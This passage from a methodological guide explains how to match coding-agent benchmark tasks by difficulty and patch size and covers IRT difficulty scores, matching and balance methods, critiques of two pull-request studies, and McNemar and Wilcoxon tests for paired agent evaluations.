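|---|---|---|---|
| BC-Bench, GPT-5.2 | 75.6% (1–10 lines) | 38.3% (11–25) | 49.2% (over 25) |
| BC-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.5% (1–10) | 49.6% (11–25) | 50.0% (over 25) |
| SWE-Bench Mobile | 20% (under 50) | | 3% (over 200) |
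| MPC-Patch-Bench | 16% (1–10) | 40% (51–200) | 19% (over 200) |

In *BC-Bench*, Sun and Hansen (2026) ran GitHub Copilot five times on each of 101 bugs in AL, the language of a Microsoft business application. The resolve rate drops from 65.1% to 42.1% for GPT-5.2 and from 70.2% to 43.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 when the reference patch touches more than one file. It also drops by more than 25 points for both models when the patch is longer than 10 lines. It doesn't fall further for the longest patches, and for GPT-5.2 it rises by 11 points. A rise of that size could easily be chance, since the middle length band has 23 tasks and the top one has 24.

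The decline is steadier in *SWE-Bench Mobile* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026), whose 50 tasks come from a commercial iPhone app. Success falls from 18% for tasks that touch one or two files to 2% for those that touch seven or more. Tian and colleagues attribute this to weak reasoning across files. But their tests check the text of the patch without building or running the app, and some look for related edits in several places. Tasks that span more files give such tests more chances to find something missing, so the scoring may account for some of the drop.

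*MobileDev-Bench* (2026) also finds resolve rates near zero for fixes across six to ten files, even when the models receive the right files to edit, so finding the files can't be the only difficulty in these fixes.

Zhang, Zheng and Lou (2026), in *MPC-Patch-Bench*, found that resolve rates were highest for tasks with medium-length fixes. Their 205 tasks concern multi-party computation, a kind of cryptography that lets several parties compute a result without sharing their data. They suggest that models do worse on the shortest fixes because these need expert precision, but the mix of libraries may also contribute. Fixes in MP-SPDZ, one of the five libraries, typically change 10 to 50 lines, and the best models solve at most 2 of its 41 tasks, apparently because it uses an unusual language. Those failures would lower the resolve rate for shorter fixes even if length had no effect on difficulty.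 The models also received the relevant source files and answered in a single response, so the benchmark measures little of an agent's ability to search.

In this benchmark too, agents resolve tasks with more tests more often, although each extra test might seem to add another chance to fail. The resolve rate is 16% for tasks with one failing-to-passing test and 36% to 39% for tasks with two or more. Zhang and colleagues suggest that tasks with more tests tend to have clearer boundaries.

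Before matching on any of these measures, researchers should plot the resolve rate against it in their own data. If the curve bends, as in BC-Bench, a ten-line difference goes with a much larger difference in resolve rate for short patches than for long ones.

### Spread, novelty and centrality

*Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan, 2026) describes the reference patch in more detail. It computes seven measures for 2,487 tasks from five benchmarks and relates them to 14,922 runs by six agents, three with Claude models and three with Qwen models.

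Two of the measures concern spread. Entropy shows how evenly a patch divides its changes among files. If the patch touches n files and file k has the share pₖ of the changed lines, then

H = −(1 / log₂ n) × Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

and H is 0 for a patch to a single file. A patch with 90 changed lines in one file and 10 in another has H = 0.47, and one with 50 in each has H = 1. Ten files with equal shares also give 1, so entropy can't replace the file count. The other measure, radius, is the share of the repository's folders that lie on the path to a changed file.

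Novelty is the number of added lines divided by the total number of added and deleted lines. It is 1 for a patch that only adds lines and 0.5 for one that replaces lines one for one. The name is a little misleading, because an added line of comments counts as much as an added line of code.

Centrality covers four measures of the code that the patch touches. The first two are the shares of the repository's import links that lead into and out of the changed modules. The third is the share of commits from the past 180 days that touched the changed files. The fourth, mass, combines the length of the changed functions with the number of branches in them, as a share of the repository's total.

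All seven measures were associated with success for all six agents. Cramér's V, which measures strength of association from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), was between 0.14 and 0.35. Entropy had the strongest association for every agent. Solved runs tended to have low spread and low centrality. The association with novelty had no consistent direction. Unsolved runs were most common at middle values of novelty, where a patch both adds and deletes lines. This fits the importance of deleted lines in the CoderForge data, since patches that only add code have none.

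Shayanfar and colleagues pooled the five benchmarks without adjusting for benchmark, and more than half the tasks came from just one. Some of these associations may therefore reflect differences between benchmarks. Shayanfar and colleagues also point out that the profile leaves out how vague a task's requirements are and whether it needs specialist knowledge.

Matching on centrality needs extra care when the signal being studied is a property of the code. A module with many import links is close to what people mean by tangled structure, so matching clean and tangled tasks on import links would remove much of the difference the researcher wants to study.

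### Difficulty from other agents' results

The simplest difficulty score based on results is the share of agents that failed the task. In *DARE*, Lee, Jung and Nam (2026) checked how much this score depends on the choice of agents. They compared four pairs of groups drawn from 125 agents that had attempted all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, ranking the tasks by failure rate within each group. The rank correlation between the groups (1 means the same order) was 0.92 for earlier against later submissions, 0.91 for one scaffold against all others, and 0.89 for stronger against weaker agents. It was 0.81 for OpenAI against Anthropic models, though those groups had only 12 and 9 agents. Failure rates from one group of agents can therefore predict fairly well how tasks rank in difficulty for other agents.

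A raw failure rate still mixes the task with the test-takers. A task that 60% of weak agents fail may be easier than one that 40% of strong agents fail. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, deals with this by estimating ability and difficulty together. Its simplest form, the Rasch model, has the same formula as the model that AIMS fitted to the results of 134 agents, with β instead of z for difficulty:

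P(agent i solves task j) = σ(θᵢ − βⱼ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − βⱼ))

If ability and difficulty are equal, the chance of success is 50%. Each extra unit of difficulty divides the odds of success by e, about 2.72.

In *CWE-bench* (2026), for example, each agent attempted 250 security tasks four times. The strongest group of agents has a 77% chance of success on the task of median difficulty. The odds are 0.77/0.23 = 3.35, so ability minus difficulty (θ − β) is ln 3.35, or 1.21. On a task one unit harder, the difference is 0.21 and the chance of success is 1/(1 + e^−0.21), or 55%. For the weakest group, the same increase in difficulty lowers the chance from 42% to 21%.

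The formula depends only on the difference between θ and β, so the zero point is arbitrary, and analysts often set the average ability to zero. Tasks that every agent solved or every agent failed are a bigger problem for matching. We can't tell from the results how far outside the agents' range such a task lies, so its difficulty estimate depends on an assumption about how rare extreme values are. Two tasks that no agent solved will look equally hard even if a slightly better agent could solve one and the other is impossible.

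Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, note that β also reflects whether a task is feasible, how strict its tests are, and how familiar it is from training data. This makes β hard to interpret, but it is useful for matching because all of these factors affect whether an agent succeeds.

### Predicting difficulty without running agents

Ge and colleagues tried to predict β from the task itself, because a new task has no results and running agents to get them is expensive. They cite an average cost of $350 to $500 to run one agent on SWE-bench Verified.

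They first fitted the Rasch model to public results. Then they described each task with an embedding (a list of numbers that a language model produces internally while reading the issue and the reference patch) and 15 rubric scores, such as how complex the fix is. Claude Opus 4.6 gave 12 of the scores after reading the issue, tests and solution, and a GPT-5.4 agent explored the repository to give the other three. A linear regression predicted β from these features. For tasks that the regression hadn't seen, they put the predicted β and each agent's known θ into the Rasch formula.

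On SWE-bench Verified, predictions that used both kinds of features had an AUROC of 0.841. Predictions based on each agent's average success rate alone had an AUROC of 0.718, and a Rasch model fitted to all the results had one of 0.945.

In a separate experiment with rubric scores only, the problem statement alone reached 0.786. Adding the repository raised this to 0.797, the tests to 0.833 and the solution to 0.845. Most of the gain on this benchmark came from the content of the tests, although the number of tests alone did poorly in MPC-Patch-Bench.

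An AUROC of 0.841 is less impressive than it sounds, because on Krsteski and Meyer's data from 17 benchmarks, assigning every task the same difficulty still gives 0.715. Most of the ranking comes from differences between agents. Krsteski and Meyer prefer the rank correlation between predicted and fitted difficulty within a benchmark. Their best predictor reaches 0.399 when trained on other tasks from the same benchmarks, and 0.225 on a benchmark it hasn't seen. Lee and colleagues, who worked only with code-repair tasks and used 151 properties of each, reach 0.476 to 0.621 on held-out sets of tasks. Even a correlation of 0.621 accounts for less than 40% of the variation in rank. Two tasks with the same predicted difficulty can therefore differ a lot in actual difficulty, so the prediction shouldn't be the only matching variable.

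### Keeping the outcome out of the difficulty score

Difficulty scores based on agents' results can make a comparison circular. Suppose a researcher runs one agent five times on every task, scores difficulty by the share of those runs that failed, and pairs clean-code and tangled-code tasks with equal scores. In those runs, the agent has the same success rate on both tasks in every pair, so the estimated effect of tangled code is zero, whatever the true effect is.

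Adding other agents' results to the difficulty score reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. The studied agent's extra failures in tangled code still raise the scores of those tasks, so each is matched with a clean-code task that is slightly too hard. If the score averages n similar agents and tangled code harms only the studied one, matching removes about 1/n of the harm from the estimate, which is half with two agents and 1% with a hundred.

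The remedy is to compute difficulty from agents or runs that are not part of the comparison. Lee and colleagues do this when they test their predictions. They use the results of two agents to adjust the predictions to each benchmark, then evaluate the predictions only against the remaining agents. A researcher with many runs of a single agent can set some aside for the difficulty score and compare the others. Setting aside more runs makes the score more precise. The standard error of a failure rate can be as high as 22 percentage points with 5 independent runs and 4.5 points with 125.

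For a code signal such as tangled code, outside agents' failure rates are not enough to measure task difficulty, because those agents worked in the same tangled code. Suppose tangled code raises every agent's failure rate by 10 percentage points. If outside agents fail a tangled-code task 50% of the time, they would have failed it 40% of the time in clean code. Matching pairs it with a clean-code task that they also fail 50% of the time. The studied agent then does equally well on both tasks, so the comparison misses the 10-point effect. The comparison can still show whether tangled code harms this agent more than others, but not whether it harms the agent at all. Showing that would require outside results from runs on a clean version of the same code, which seldom exists.

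### Which measures to combine

For a model signal, such as run length or testing before editing, it is best to match tasks on Rasch difficulty estimated from outside agents' results, or on those agents' plain failure rate if they all attempted the same tasks. The outside agents should be close in ability to the studied agent, because if they solve every task, their results can't separate the tasks it finds easy from those it finds hard. Paired tasks should also have similar numbers of lines added, lines deleted and hunks, since a longer fix takes more steps to write even when it is no harder. Without outside results, the next best option is to match on these three counts and the human time estimate, preferably with both tasks from the same repository.

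When studying a code signal, researchers should not measure difficulty by the results of agents that worked in the same code. To estimate the signal's direct effect, they should match pairs on the number of lines added, lines deleted, hunks and files, and on whether the task is a bug fix or a feature request. They should also match on the clarity of the issue text, because wording often matters for tasks of middling difficulty. They should not match on centrality when it overlaps with the signal.

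When a study estimates the total effect of a code signal, every measure of the reference patch is a possible mediator, so researchers can match tasks only on properties of the request: its type, its clarity and the number of separate behaviors it asks for. The match will be coarse. In the experiment by Ge and colleagues, the problem statement alone improved the result from a baseline of 0.718 to 0.786, while all the sources together improved it to 0.845. This kind of matching therefore needs more pairs and is likely to leave larger differences in difficulty within them.

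## Building pairs from different tasks

Once a researcher has chosen how to measure difficulty, building the pairs takes seven steps:

1. Define the two levels of the signal, such as clean and tangled code.
2. Choose the matching variables without looking at which tasks the agent resolved.
3. Replace skewed sizes, such as patch size, with their logarithms.
4. Require both members of a pair to agree exactly on categories such as repository or language.
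5. Within each category, pair every task that carries the signal with the most similar task that doesn't, provided the difference is within a caliper (the largest difference a pair may have).
6. Drop the tasks that have no partner.
7. Compare the two groups on every available variable, and return to an earlier step if they still differ.

The researcher looks at the outcomes only after the last step.

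### Preparing the tasks

Most code signals are scores rather than yes-or-no properties, so the first step needs a cutoff. A cutoff at the median puts nearly identical code in different groups. Comparing the most tangled third of the tasks with the least tangled third gives a sharper contrast, but the result doesn't apply to moderately tangled code.

The outcomes should be hidden because there are many reasonable ways to match. Suppose five calipers give gaps of 4, 7, 9, 10 and 13 points, and the researcher reports 13. King and Nielsen (2019), in *Why Propensity Scores Should Not Be Used for Matching*, show that picking among estimates after seeing them is biased even if each procedure is unbiased. Public benchmark results usually list the outcome next to the task, so it is safest to remove that column until the pairs are final. (Outside agents' results can stay if they serve as the difficulty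 score.) Stuart notes that with the outcomes hidden, a researcher can repeat the matching many times and keep the version in which the groups are most alike.

Sometimes a matching variable almost determines the signal. If all the tangled tasks come from one repository and all the clean ones from another, no tangled task can be paired with a clean one from the same repository. Dropping repository as a matching variable would allow pairs, but they couldn't separate the effect of tangling from the effects of other differences between the repositories.

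On a log scale, ten extra lines make more difference in a short patch than in a long one. Patches of 5 and 15 lines differ by ln 3 = 1.10, while patches of 500 and 510 lines differ by only 0.02. Some counts, such as the number of deleted lines, are often zero, and using ln(1 + count) avoids taking the logarithm of zero.

### Four ways to find a partner

Exact matching requires the members of a pair to have the same value on every variable. This leaves no difference on those variables, but matches quickly become scarce. Stuart cites a 1947 study by Chapin that started with 671 treated subjects and 523 controls and found only 23 pairs that matched on six categories.

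Coarsened exact matching sorts each variable into bins and requires both tasks in a pair to be in the same bins. The small and large patches in the 200-task example are two such bins. Wan (2026), in *Examining the Efficacy of Coarsened Exact Matching*, objects that the word "exact" is misleading because tasks in the same bin still differ, usually in a consistent direction. If tangled code has larger patches overall, it will probably have larger patches within the "large" bin too. Collecting more tasks doesn't remove this difference.

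Narrower bins reduce the bias. Stuart reports Cochran's result that five groups remove at least 90% of the bias from a single variable. With several variables, however, many bins soon have no tasks in them. One default rule creates log₂ n + 1 bins per variable, rounded up, so 200 tasks give nine bins per variable. Three variables then give 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 combinations, most of which contain no task.

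Nearest-neighbour matching pairs each tangled task with the closest clean one, without using bins. The simplest version, greedy matching, takes the tangled tasks one at a time and never revises an earlier choice. Suppose the tangled tasks have patches of 20 and 12 lines and the clean ones have patches of 15 and 40. If greedy matching starts with the 20-line task, it pairs it with the 15-line one, which leaves the 12-line task paired with the 40-line one. Optimal matching minimizes the total distance over all pairs, so it pairs 12 with 15 and 20 with 40. Under a caliper that allows one patch to be at most twice as long as the other, greedy matching finds one pair and optimal matching finds two.

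According to Stuart, the two methods tend to select about the same controls, but optimal matching pairs them better. So it's the better choice when the analysis depends on individual pairs rather than group averages.

To find the nearest neighbour on several numerical variables, the researcher has to combine them into one distance. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance:

D = (xᵢ − xⱼ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (xᵢ − xⱼ)

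Here xᵢ lists the values for task i, such as log lines added, log lines deleted and number of hunks, and Σ is the covariance matrix of these variables. The formula puts the variables on a common scale and avoids counting the same information twice when two of them are correlated. Stuart says the formula can work quite well with fewer than eight variables.

Propensity-score matching reduces all the variables to one number, the probability that a task carries the signal given its other properties:

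e(X) = P(T = 1 | X)

Researchers usually use logistic regression to estimate each task's chance of being in tangled code, then pair tasks with similar scores. Two tasks can have the same score for different reasons. For example, a 10-line patch in an old module and a 200-line patch in a new one might each have a 40% chance. The method treats these tasks as equivalent and relies on such differences canceling out over many pairs.

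King and Nielsen argue that this makes propensity scores a poor basis for matching. Other matching methods approximate an experiment that sorts similar units into blocks and then randomizes within each block, while propensity-score matching approximates one that randomizes each unit separately, without blocks. Once the treated and control groups are roughly alike, discarding more pairs by propensity score amounts to discarding them at random, which makes the remaining groups less alike.

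Wan replies that the differences left after matching on an accurate propensity score are random, so they don't bias the estimate, whereas those left inside bins are systematic. Wan also points out that King and Nielsen's measures of imbalance ignore the direction of each difference, so differences in opposite directions can't cancel.

Both arguments have some force, but random differences are unlikely to cancel out in a benchmark with a few hundred tasks. With three or four matching variables, it's better to match on them directly, which Wan accepts can be more precise if it yields about as many pairs. With a dozen variables, direct matching would discard most of the tasks, so the propensity score becomes the practical choice.

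### Calipers and overlap

A narrow caliper gives closer pairs but fewer of them, so it reduces bias and makes the estimate noisier. Researchers usually state the caliper's width in standard deviations. Austin (2010), in *Optimal caliper widths for propensity-score matching*, tried 50 widths, from 0.05 to 2.5 standard deviations, on simulated data with 10,000 subjects and ten background variables. Austin recommends 0.2, which removed at least 98% of the bias and was at or near the width with the smallest overall error when at least some of the variables were continuous.

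The simulations matched on the log-odds of the propensity score, so 0.2 is only a starting point for patch size. Converting the caliper back into lines lets someone who knows the codebase judge whether paired patches are similar enough. If the logarithm of patch size has a standard deviation of 1.2, the caliper is 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.24, and one patch can be up to e^0.24 = 1.27 times as long as the other. A 20-line patch can then have a partner of 16 to 25 lines.

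No caliper helps where the groups don't overlap, for example if tangled code has patches of up to 400 lines and clean code has none above 150. A regression that included patches above 150 lines would have to extrapolate how the agent would do on them in clean code. Limiting the study to patches of up to 150 lines avoids this, and it shows readers which tasks the study covers more clearly than a range of propensity scores would.

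### Checking that the groups are balanced

The usual measure of balance is the standardized mean difference, which expresses the gap between two group averages in standard deviations:

d = (x̄₁ − x̄₀) / √((s₁² + s₀²) / 2)

Here x̄₁ and x̄₀ are the averages for tangled and clean code, and s₁ and s₀ are the standard deviations. For a yes-or-no property with share p, s² is p(1 − p). In the 200-task example, 30% of the tangled tasks and 70% of the clean ones have small patches, so before matching

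d = (0.30 − 0.70) / √((0.21 + 0.21) / 2) = −0.40 / 0.458 = −0.87

After matching, half of the tasks in each group have small patches and d is 0. (Stuart advises using the same standard deviation before and after matching, so that d changes only if the averages do.)

That zero means only that the groups match on the two bins, and patch sizes can still differ within a bin. Suppose the average log patch size among the 30 large-patch pairs is 4.38 in tangled code and 4.09 in clean code, or about 80 and 60 lines, with a standard deviation of 0.6 in each group. Then d is 0.29/0.6 = 0.48, a considerable difference, even though the groups look perfectly matched in the table.

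Researchers often check balance with a significance test instead, which would miss the problem here. For two groups of n tasks, the t statistic is d × √(n/2). With 30 pairs, this is 0.48 × √15 = 1.86, which gives a p-value of about 0.07, so the difference in patch size is not significant at the usual 0.05 level. If the researcher discarded half of the pairs at random, t would typically fall to about 1.3, and the groups would seem more alike even though the tasks had not become better matched. With 300 pairs and the same d, t would be 5.9. The test result depends on both the imbalance and the number of pairs, but only the imbalance biases the comparison.

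The bias from this size difference depends on how strongly patch size affects success. If the agent's success rate drops by 10 percentage points for each unit of log size, a difference of 0.29 contributes 2.9 points to the gap among large patches. The researcher can narrow the bins, match on log size within them, or adjust for the remaining difference with a regression.

Many researchers treat an absolute d above 0.1 as a meaningful imbalance, though there is no consensus on the cutoff (Austin, 2009, *Balance diagnostics for comparing the distribution of baseline covariates between treatment groups*). For a regression adjustment to be trustworthy, Stuart allows an absolute d of up to 0.25 and requires a variance ratio between 0.5 and 2. A smaller difference is always better, especially on variables that strongly predict success.

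Matching can make the differences between groups very small when there are plenty of candidates. Austin matched heart-attack patients who left the hospital with a statin prescription to patients who left without one, using a propensity score based on 24 variables. The largest standardized difference between the groups fell from 0.91 to 0.03. Although there were about twice as many patients without a prescription, 619 of the 3,049 statin patients could not be matched.

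Small studies often won't reach such figures for variables they didn't match on. Austin shows that if two independent groups of n differ only by chance, d has a standard deviation of √(2/n). With 60 tasks per group that is 0.18, so even randomly assigned groups would often differ by more than 0.1. A chance difference of that size can still affect the result and is worth adjusting for.

### Which tasks the 60 pairs describe

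In the 200-task example, matching within patch size uses all 30 small-patch tasks in tangled code and all 30 large-patch tasks in clean code. It leaves out 40 small-patch tasks in clean code and 40 large-patch tasks in tangled code. The resulting 10-point estimate applies to a set of tasks in which half have large patches, compared with 70% of all the tasks in tangled code.

This makes no difference if the gap is 10 points for both small and large patches. If the gap is 15 points for small patches and 5 for large ones, as in the earlier example, the 60 pairs still give an average gap of 10 points, but the average for the tangled code's own mix of tasks is 8. A maintainer deciding whether to clean up the tangled code needs the 8-point figure.

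One way to get an estimate that reflects the tangled code's actual mix of patch sizes is to use clean tasks in more than one pair. All 70 large-patch tasks in tangled code then have a partner, and each of the 30 in clean code appears in a little more than two pairs on average. The estimate depends heavily on those 30 tasks, and the analysis has to account for their repeated use. Another way is to keep the 60 pairs and give the small-patch pairs a total weight of 30% and the large-patch pairs 70%.

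The weights work here because the large-patch tasks with partners were chosen at random, so those 30 represent the 40 without partners. But a caliper discards tasks selectively. If it drops the tangled tasks with the largest patches, we can't estimate how tangling affects those tasks by weighting the remaining pairs.

### Pull requests that touch deployment files

*Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (Soualhi and Suleiman, 2026) uses these methods to test whether agents' pull requests take longer to merge when they change deployment infrastructure as well as application code. Deployment infrastructure means the files that control how a project's code is tested, packaged and put into service. The signal is a property of the change, and the outcome is the number of hours between opening and merging.

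They used two collections of pull requests from GitHub, AIDev and MOSAIC-3M, and kept those opened in June or July 2025 and merged by the end of August. Each pull request with infrastructure changes had to agree with its partner on four categories:

- the agent that wrote it
- the part of the repository it mainly changed, such as the frontend or the backend
- whether it changed any test files
- the group of programming languages the repository belonged to

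Within these categories, a greedy algorithm matched pull requests to the partner with the closest log count of application files. It started with the largest pull requests, used each partner once, and applied a caliper of 0.28 standard deviations. Soualhi and Suleiman set the caliper slightly above the usual 0.2 to 0.25 because file counts are whole numbers.

| | AIDev | MOSAIC-3M |
|---|---|---|
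| Pull requests with infrastructure changes | 979 | 121 |
| Dropped without a partner | 292 (30%) | 41 (34%) |
| Pairs | 687 | 80 |
| Median application files, with and without infrastructure changes | 6 and 6 | 4 and 4 |
| Median hours to merge, with and without infrastructure changes | 16.60 and 3.47 | 2.21 and 2.93 |
| Ratio of merge times from a regression (95% interval) | 3.24 (2.55 to 4.12) | 0.79 (0.38 to 1.67) |

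(The paper elsewhere counts 117 such pull requests in MOSAIC-3M.)

Soualhi and Suleiman attribute the losses to extreme size, so the result applies to pull requests of ordinary size. It also provides very little evidence about Claude Code in AIDev, because file lists were missing for 94.5% of that agent's pull requests.

The paper gives little evidence that the pairs are balanced. The caliper keeps the number of application files similar within each pair, but the paper reports no standardized differences for that number or for any other covariate, such as the number of lines changed. More seriously, the two members of a pair can come from different repositories. Projects where agents edit deployment files may also have slower reviewers, and that alone could produce a delay. The regression adjusts for a repository's popularity, which is a poor substitute for its usual review time.

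In AIDev, the two groups' median merge times differ by 13.13 hours, but the median difference *within pairs* is 0.84 hours. The two figures can differ this much because many pull requests merge within minutes while others wait for days. In half of the pairs, the pull request with infrastructure changes merged sooner than its partner or took at most about 50 minutes longer. The 13.13-hour figure therefore doesn't measure how much sooner a typical pull request would merge without infrastructure changes.

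MOSAIC-3M shows no delay. Soualhi and Suleiman attribute this partly to the small number of pairs, but the two intervals in the table don't overlap, so the small sample alone doesn't explain the disagreement. They also note that 56% of the MOSAIC-3M pull requests with infrastructure changes merged without human review, compared with 43% in AIDev.

Two of the matching variables, test files and the number of application files, may be consequences of the signal. An agent that sets up automated testing may add tests for it to run, and a new deployment setting can require changes in the code that reads it. If the signal does affect these variables, matching on them removes part of the delay that infrastructure changes cause. The agent and the language can't be consequences of the signal, and the part of the repository probably isn't one, since Soualhi and Suleiman determined it from the application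 files alone.

The regression adjusts for lines changed, which in AIDev includes every revision made before the merge. If an infrastructure change fails its automated checks and the agent has to rework it, the rework is part of the delay under study. Adjusting for lines changed therefore probably makes the ratio of 3.24 too small.

The study also includes only merged pull requests, and the signal may affect whether a pull request merges. Soualhi and Suleiman say this restriction makes their estimate of the delay conservative, but that is true only if the unmerged pull requests would have been especially slow.

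### Agent and human pull requests in one repository

In *VeeReview*, Dautovi and Wu (2026) matched agents' pull requests with people's from the same repositories and asked whether the agents' contained less evidence of testing and other checks. They looked for evidence at four levels: whether the change meets its stated requirement, whether the whole system works, whether its parts work together, and whether a changed module has a unit test. They used a language model to judge the first three levels and a fixed rule, based on the changed files and the repository's existing tests, for the last.

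Each agent pull request had to be paired with a human pull request from the same repository, opened within 90 days of it. The algorithm preferred a match in the same size band, with boundaries at 50, 200, 1,000 and 5,000 changed lines, and within that band it chose the one closest in time. If the band had no candidate, it chose the one closest in log size, with no limit on the size difference. It used each human pull request only once and started with the repositories that had the most agent pull requests to match. Following the sample's original order instead would have lost about 35 of every 1,000 pairs.

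Of 3,760 sampled agent pull requests, 2,194 had no eligible partner and another 102 had no usable size. That left 1,464 pairs, of which Dautovi and Wu could score 1,454. Only 814 of the 1,464 pairs had both members in the same size band.

They report balance in more detail than Soualhi and Suleiman. The last column below applies the formula for d to their percentages.

| | Agent | Human | d |
|---|---|---|---|
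| Median lines changed | 84 | 65 | |
| Mean lines changed | 1,259 | 466 | |
| Links to an issue | 29.7% | 11.6% | 0.46 |
| Includes tests | 32.5% | 23.7% | 0.20 |

The size difference follows partly from the matching rule. A 55-line agent pull request would be paired with a 190-line human one opened the same day rather than a 56-line one opened a week later, because all three are in the same size band. The fallback can pair pull requests that differ even more in size. A caliper on log size would have prevented this, but it would also have excluded some of the 650 pairs outside the bands.

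The pairs also come from an unusual part of the sample. A project in which one person does everything through an agent has no human pull requests to pair with the agent's. OpenAI's Codex wrote 29.5% of the agent pull requests that Dautovi and Wu kept, but 78.5% of the rest. Maintainers merged 55.8% of the kept agent pull requests and 79.4% of the rest.

Contrary to Dautovi and Wu's prediction, agents included the checks more often. Among pull requests to which a level applied, the gap for the corresponding check was 16 to 18 percentage points at the three levels judged by the model and 6.1 points at the level decided by rule. Dautovi and Wu then recalculated the gaps as if both groups had the same mix of sizes, issue links and included tests. The first three gaps fell to between 6.8 and 10.8 points, and the fourth fell to −1.2 (95% interval −3.9 to 2.4).

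The smaller figures aren't necessarily more accurate. Including a test is one way to pass the unit-test rule, so holding test inclusion fixed removes part of the outcome. Without that adjustment, the fourth gap is 3.1 points (−0.4 to 7.1). Linking to an issue may also be part of how agents work, and so a consequence of authorship.

A larger problem is that the outcome measure isn't reliable. The instrument agreed with the final human labels in 4% to 60% of cases, depending on the level, which is below the 80% that Dautovi and Wu had required. The two human raters also barely agreed with each other (κ = 0.154, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Closer matching wouldn't show whether agents provide more checks or the scoring model gives more credit to the way agents present their work.

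Matching on repository is safe, and matching on opening date probably is too, but a patch's size likely depends on whether an agent or a person wrote it. Size here is the length of the patch they wrote, not of a reference patch. If agents write more lines for the same job, a 100-line agent patch will tend to be paired with a human patch that does a bigger job. Matching on size is acceptable for predicting which of two finished patches includes its checks. To learn whether agents check their work less than people would on the same job, Dautovi and Wu would have to match on properties of the request instead.

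## Testing the difference and choosing the sample size

In the 60 matched pairs of the invented example, the agent solves 33 of the clean-code tasks and 27 of the tangled-code ones, a gap of 10 percentage points. How easily chance could produce such a gap depends on how the successes fall within the pairs. Suppose they fall like this:

| | Tangled-code task solved | Tangled-code task failed |
|---|---|---|
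| Clean-code task solved | 17 | 16 |
| Clean-code task failed | 10 | 17 |

### McNemar's test

A discordant pair is one in which the agent solves one task and fails the other. There are 26 of them here, and only they tell us which kind of code does better. The 17 pairs with two successes add equally to both success rates, and the 17 pairs with two failures add to neither. Both groups cancel when we subtract one rate from the other:

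(17 + 16)/60 − (17 + 10)/60 = 16/60 − 10/60 = 10 points

The other 34 pairs still affect the size of the gap because they count in the denominator. A split of 16 to 10 is a gap of 10 percentage points among 60 pairs but 1 percentage point among 600.

Quinn McNemar's test, from 1947, uses this fact. If tangling has no effect and the matching has left no bias, a discordant pair is as likely to favor one kind of code as the other, like a fair coin toss. Let b be the number of pairs in which the agent solves only the clean-code task and c the number in which it solves only the tangled-code task. Then b behaves like the number of heads in b + c tosses, with an average of (b + c)/2 and a standard deviation of √(b + c)/2. Subtracting the average from b and dividing by the standard deviation gives

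z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

For a split of 16 to 10, z is 6/√26 = 1.18. The normal approximation gives a two-sided p-value of 0.24, the probability of a split at least this uneven if tangling has no effect. The exact test uses coin-toss probabilities instead. The chance of 10 or fewer heads in 26 tosses is 0.163, and doubling it to cover a split in either direction gives p = 0.33.

The two versions differ because the exact test is overcautious. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated false-alarm rates for 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs and no real effect. A test at the 5% level should give a false alarm at most 5% of the time, but the exact version's rate never exceeded 3.7% and averaged 2%. The normal approximation's rate exceeded 5% in 29% of the scenarios but never exceeded 5.4%. They recommend a compromise, the mid-p version,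 which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value. Its false-alarm rate never exceeded 5%. For the 16-to-10 split, it gives 0.33 − 0.08 = 0.25, so the evidence is weak under all three versions.

Evaluators of agents still use the exact version. *The Regression Tax* (2026) applies it to 486 tasks that agents attempted with and without libraries of reusable skills. A library can fix many tasks without a statistically significant net gain if it breaks nearly as many.

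A confidence interval is more useful than the p-value, because it shows which effects the data still allow. For N pairs, the standard error of the difference is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/N) / N = √25.4 / 60 = 8.4 points

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of 10 points, from about −6 to +26. Tangling could be making the agent fail an additional quarter of all the tasks, or it could be helping slightly.

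### How many pairs to collect

Power is the chance that a study finds a significant result if the effect is real. Researchers usually aim for 80% power at the 5% level. Let ψ be the share of pairs that are discordant and δ the difference the study should be able to detect. The number of pairs it needs is then approximately

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ψ − δ²) / δ²

With ψ = 26/60 and δ = 0.10, the required number of pairs is 7.85 × 0.423 / 0.01, or 333 after rounding up. Connor's slightly fuller formula gives 338, so the study needs about 340 pairs. With 60 pairs, it has roughly a one-in-five chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points.

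In the example, 200 tasks yielded 60 pairs. At that rate, 340 pairs would take about 1,130 tasks, more than twice as many as SWE-bench Verified contains. Detecting a 5-point difference would take about 1,350 pairs, since halving δ roughly quadruples N. If closer matching cut the share of discordant pairs from 43% to 20%, about 150 pairs would be enough to detect a 10-point difference.

The value of δ should be the smallest difference that would change a decision, such as whether to clean up a module. A pilot study is a good source for ψ but a poor one for δ, because an effect estimated from a few dozen pairs can easily be twice the true one. Testing many signals also requires more pairs. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, calculates that holding the overall false-alarm rate at 5% across 40 comparisons multiplies N by up to 2.11. Adding pairs does not remove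 bias from hidden differences between the tasks.

### Testing token counts and steps

McNemar's test needs a pass-or-fail outcome. For tokens, steps or minutes, researchers often use the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which works on the difference within each pair:

1. Subtract the clean-code value from the tangled-code value.
2. Rank the differences by size, ignoring their signs and leaving out zeros.
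3. Add up the ranks of the positive differences and, separately, those of the negative ones.
4. Compare the smaller sum with what random signs would produce.

Suppose the tangled-code run takes 30, 12, 8 and 5 more steps than its match in four pairs and 3 fewer in the fifth. The negative difference is the smallest in size, so it has rank 1, and the positive and negative ranks sum to 14 and 1. Only 2 of the 32 possible patterns of signs give a negative sum of 1 or less, so the two-sided p-value is 4/32 = 0.125. Five pairs cannot give a significant result at the 0.05 level, since even five positive differences have p = 2/32 = 0.06.

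Taking logarithms of token counts before subtracting is usually better. Otherwise, the largest tasks get the highest ranks simply because they use more tokens.

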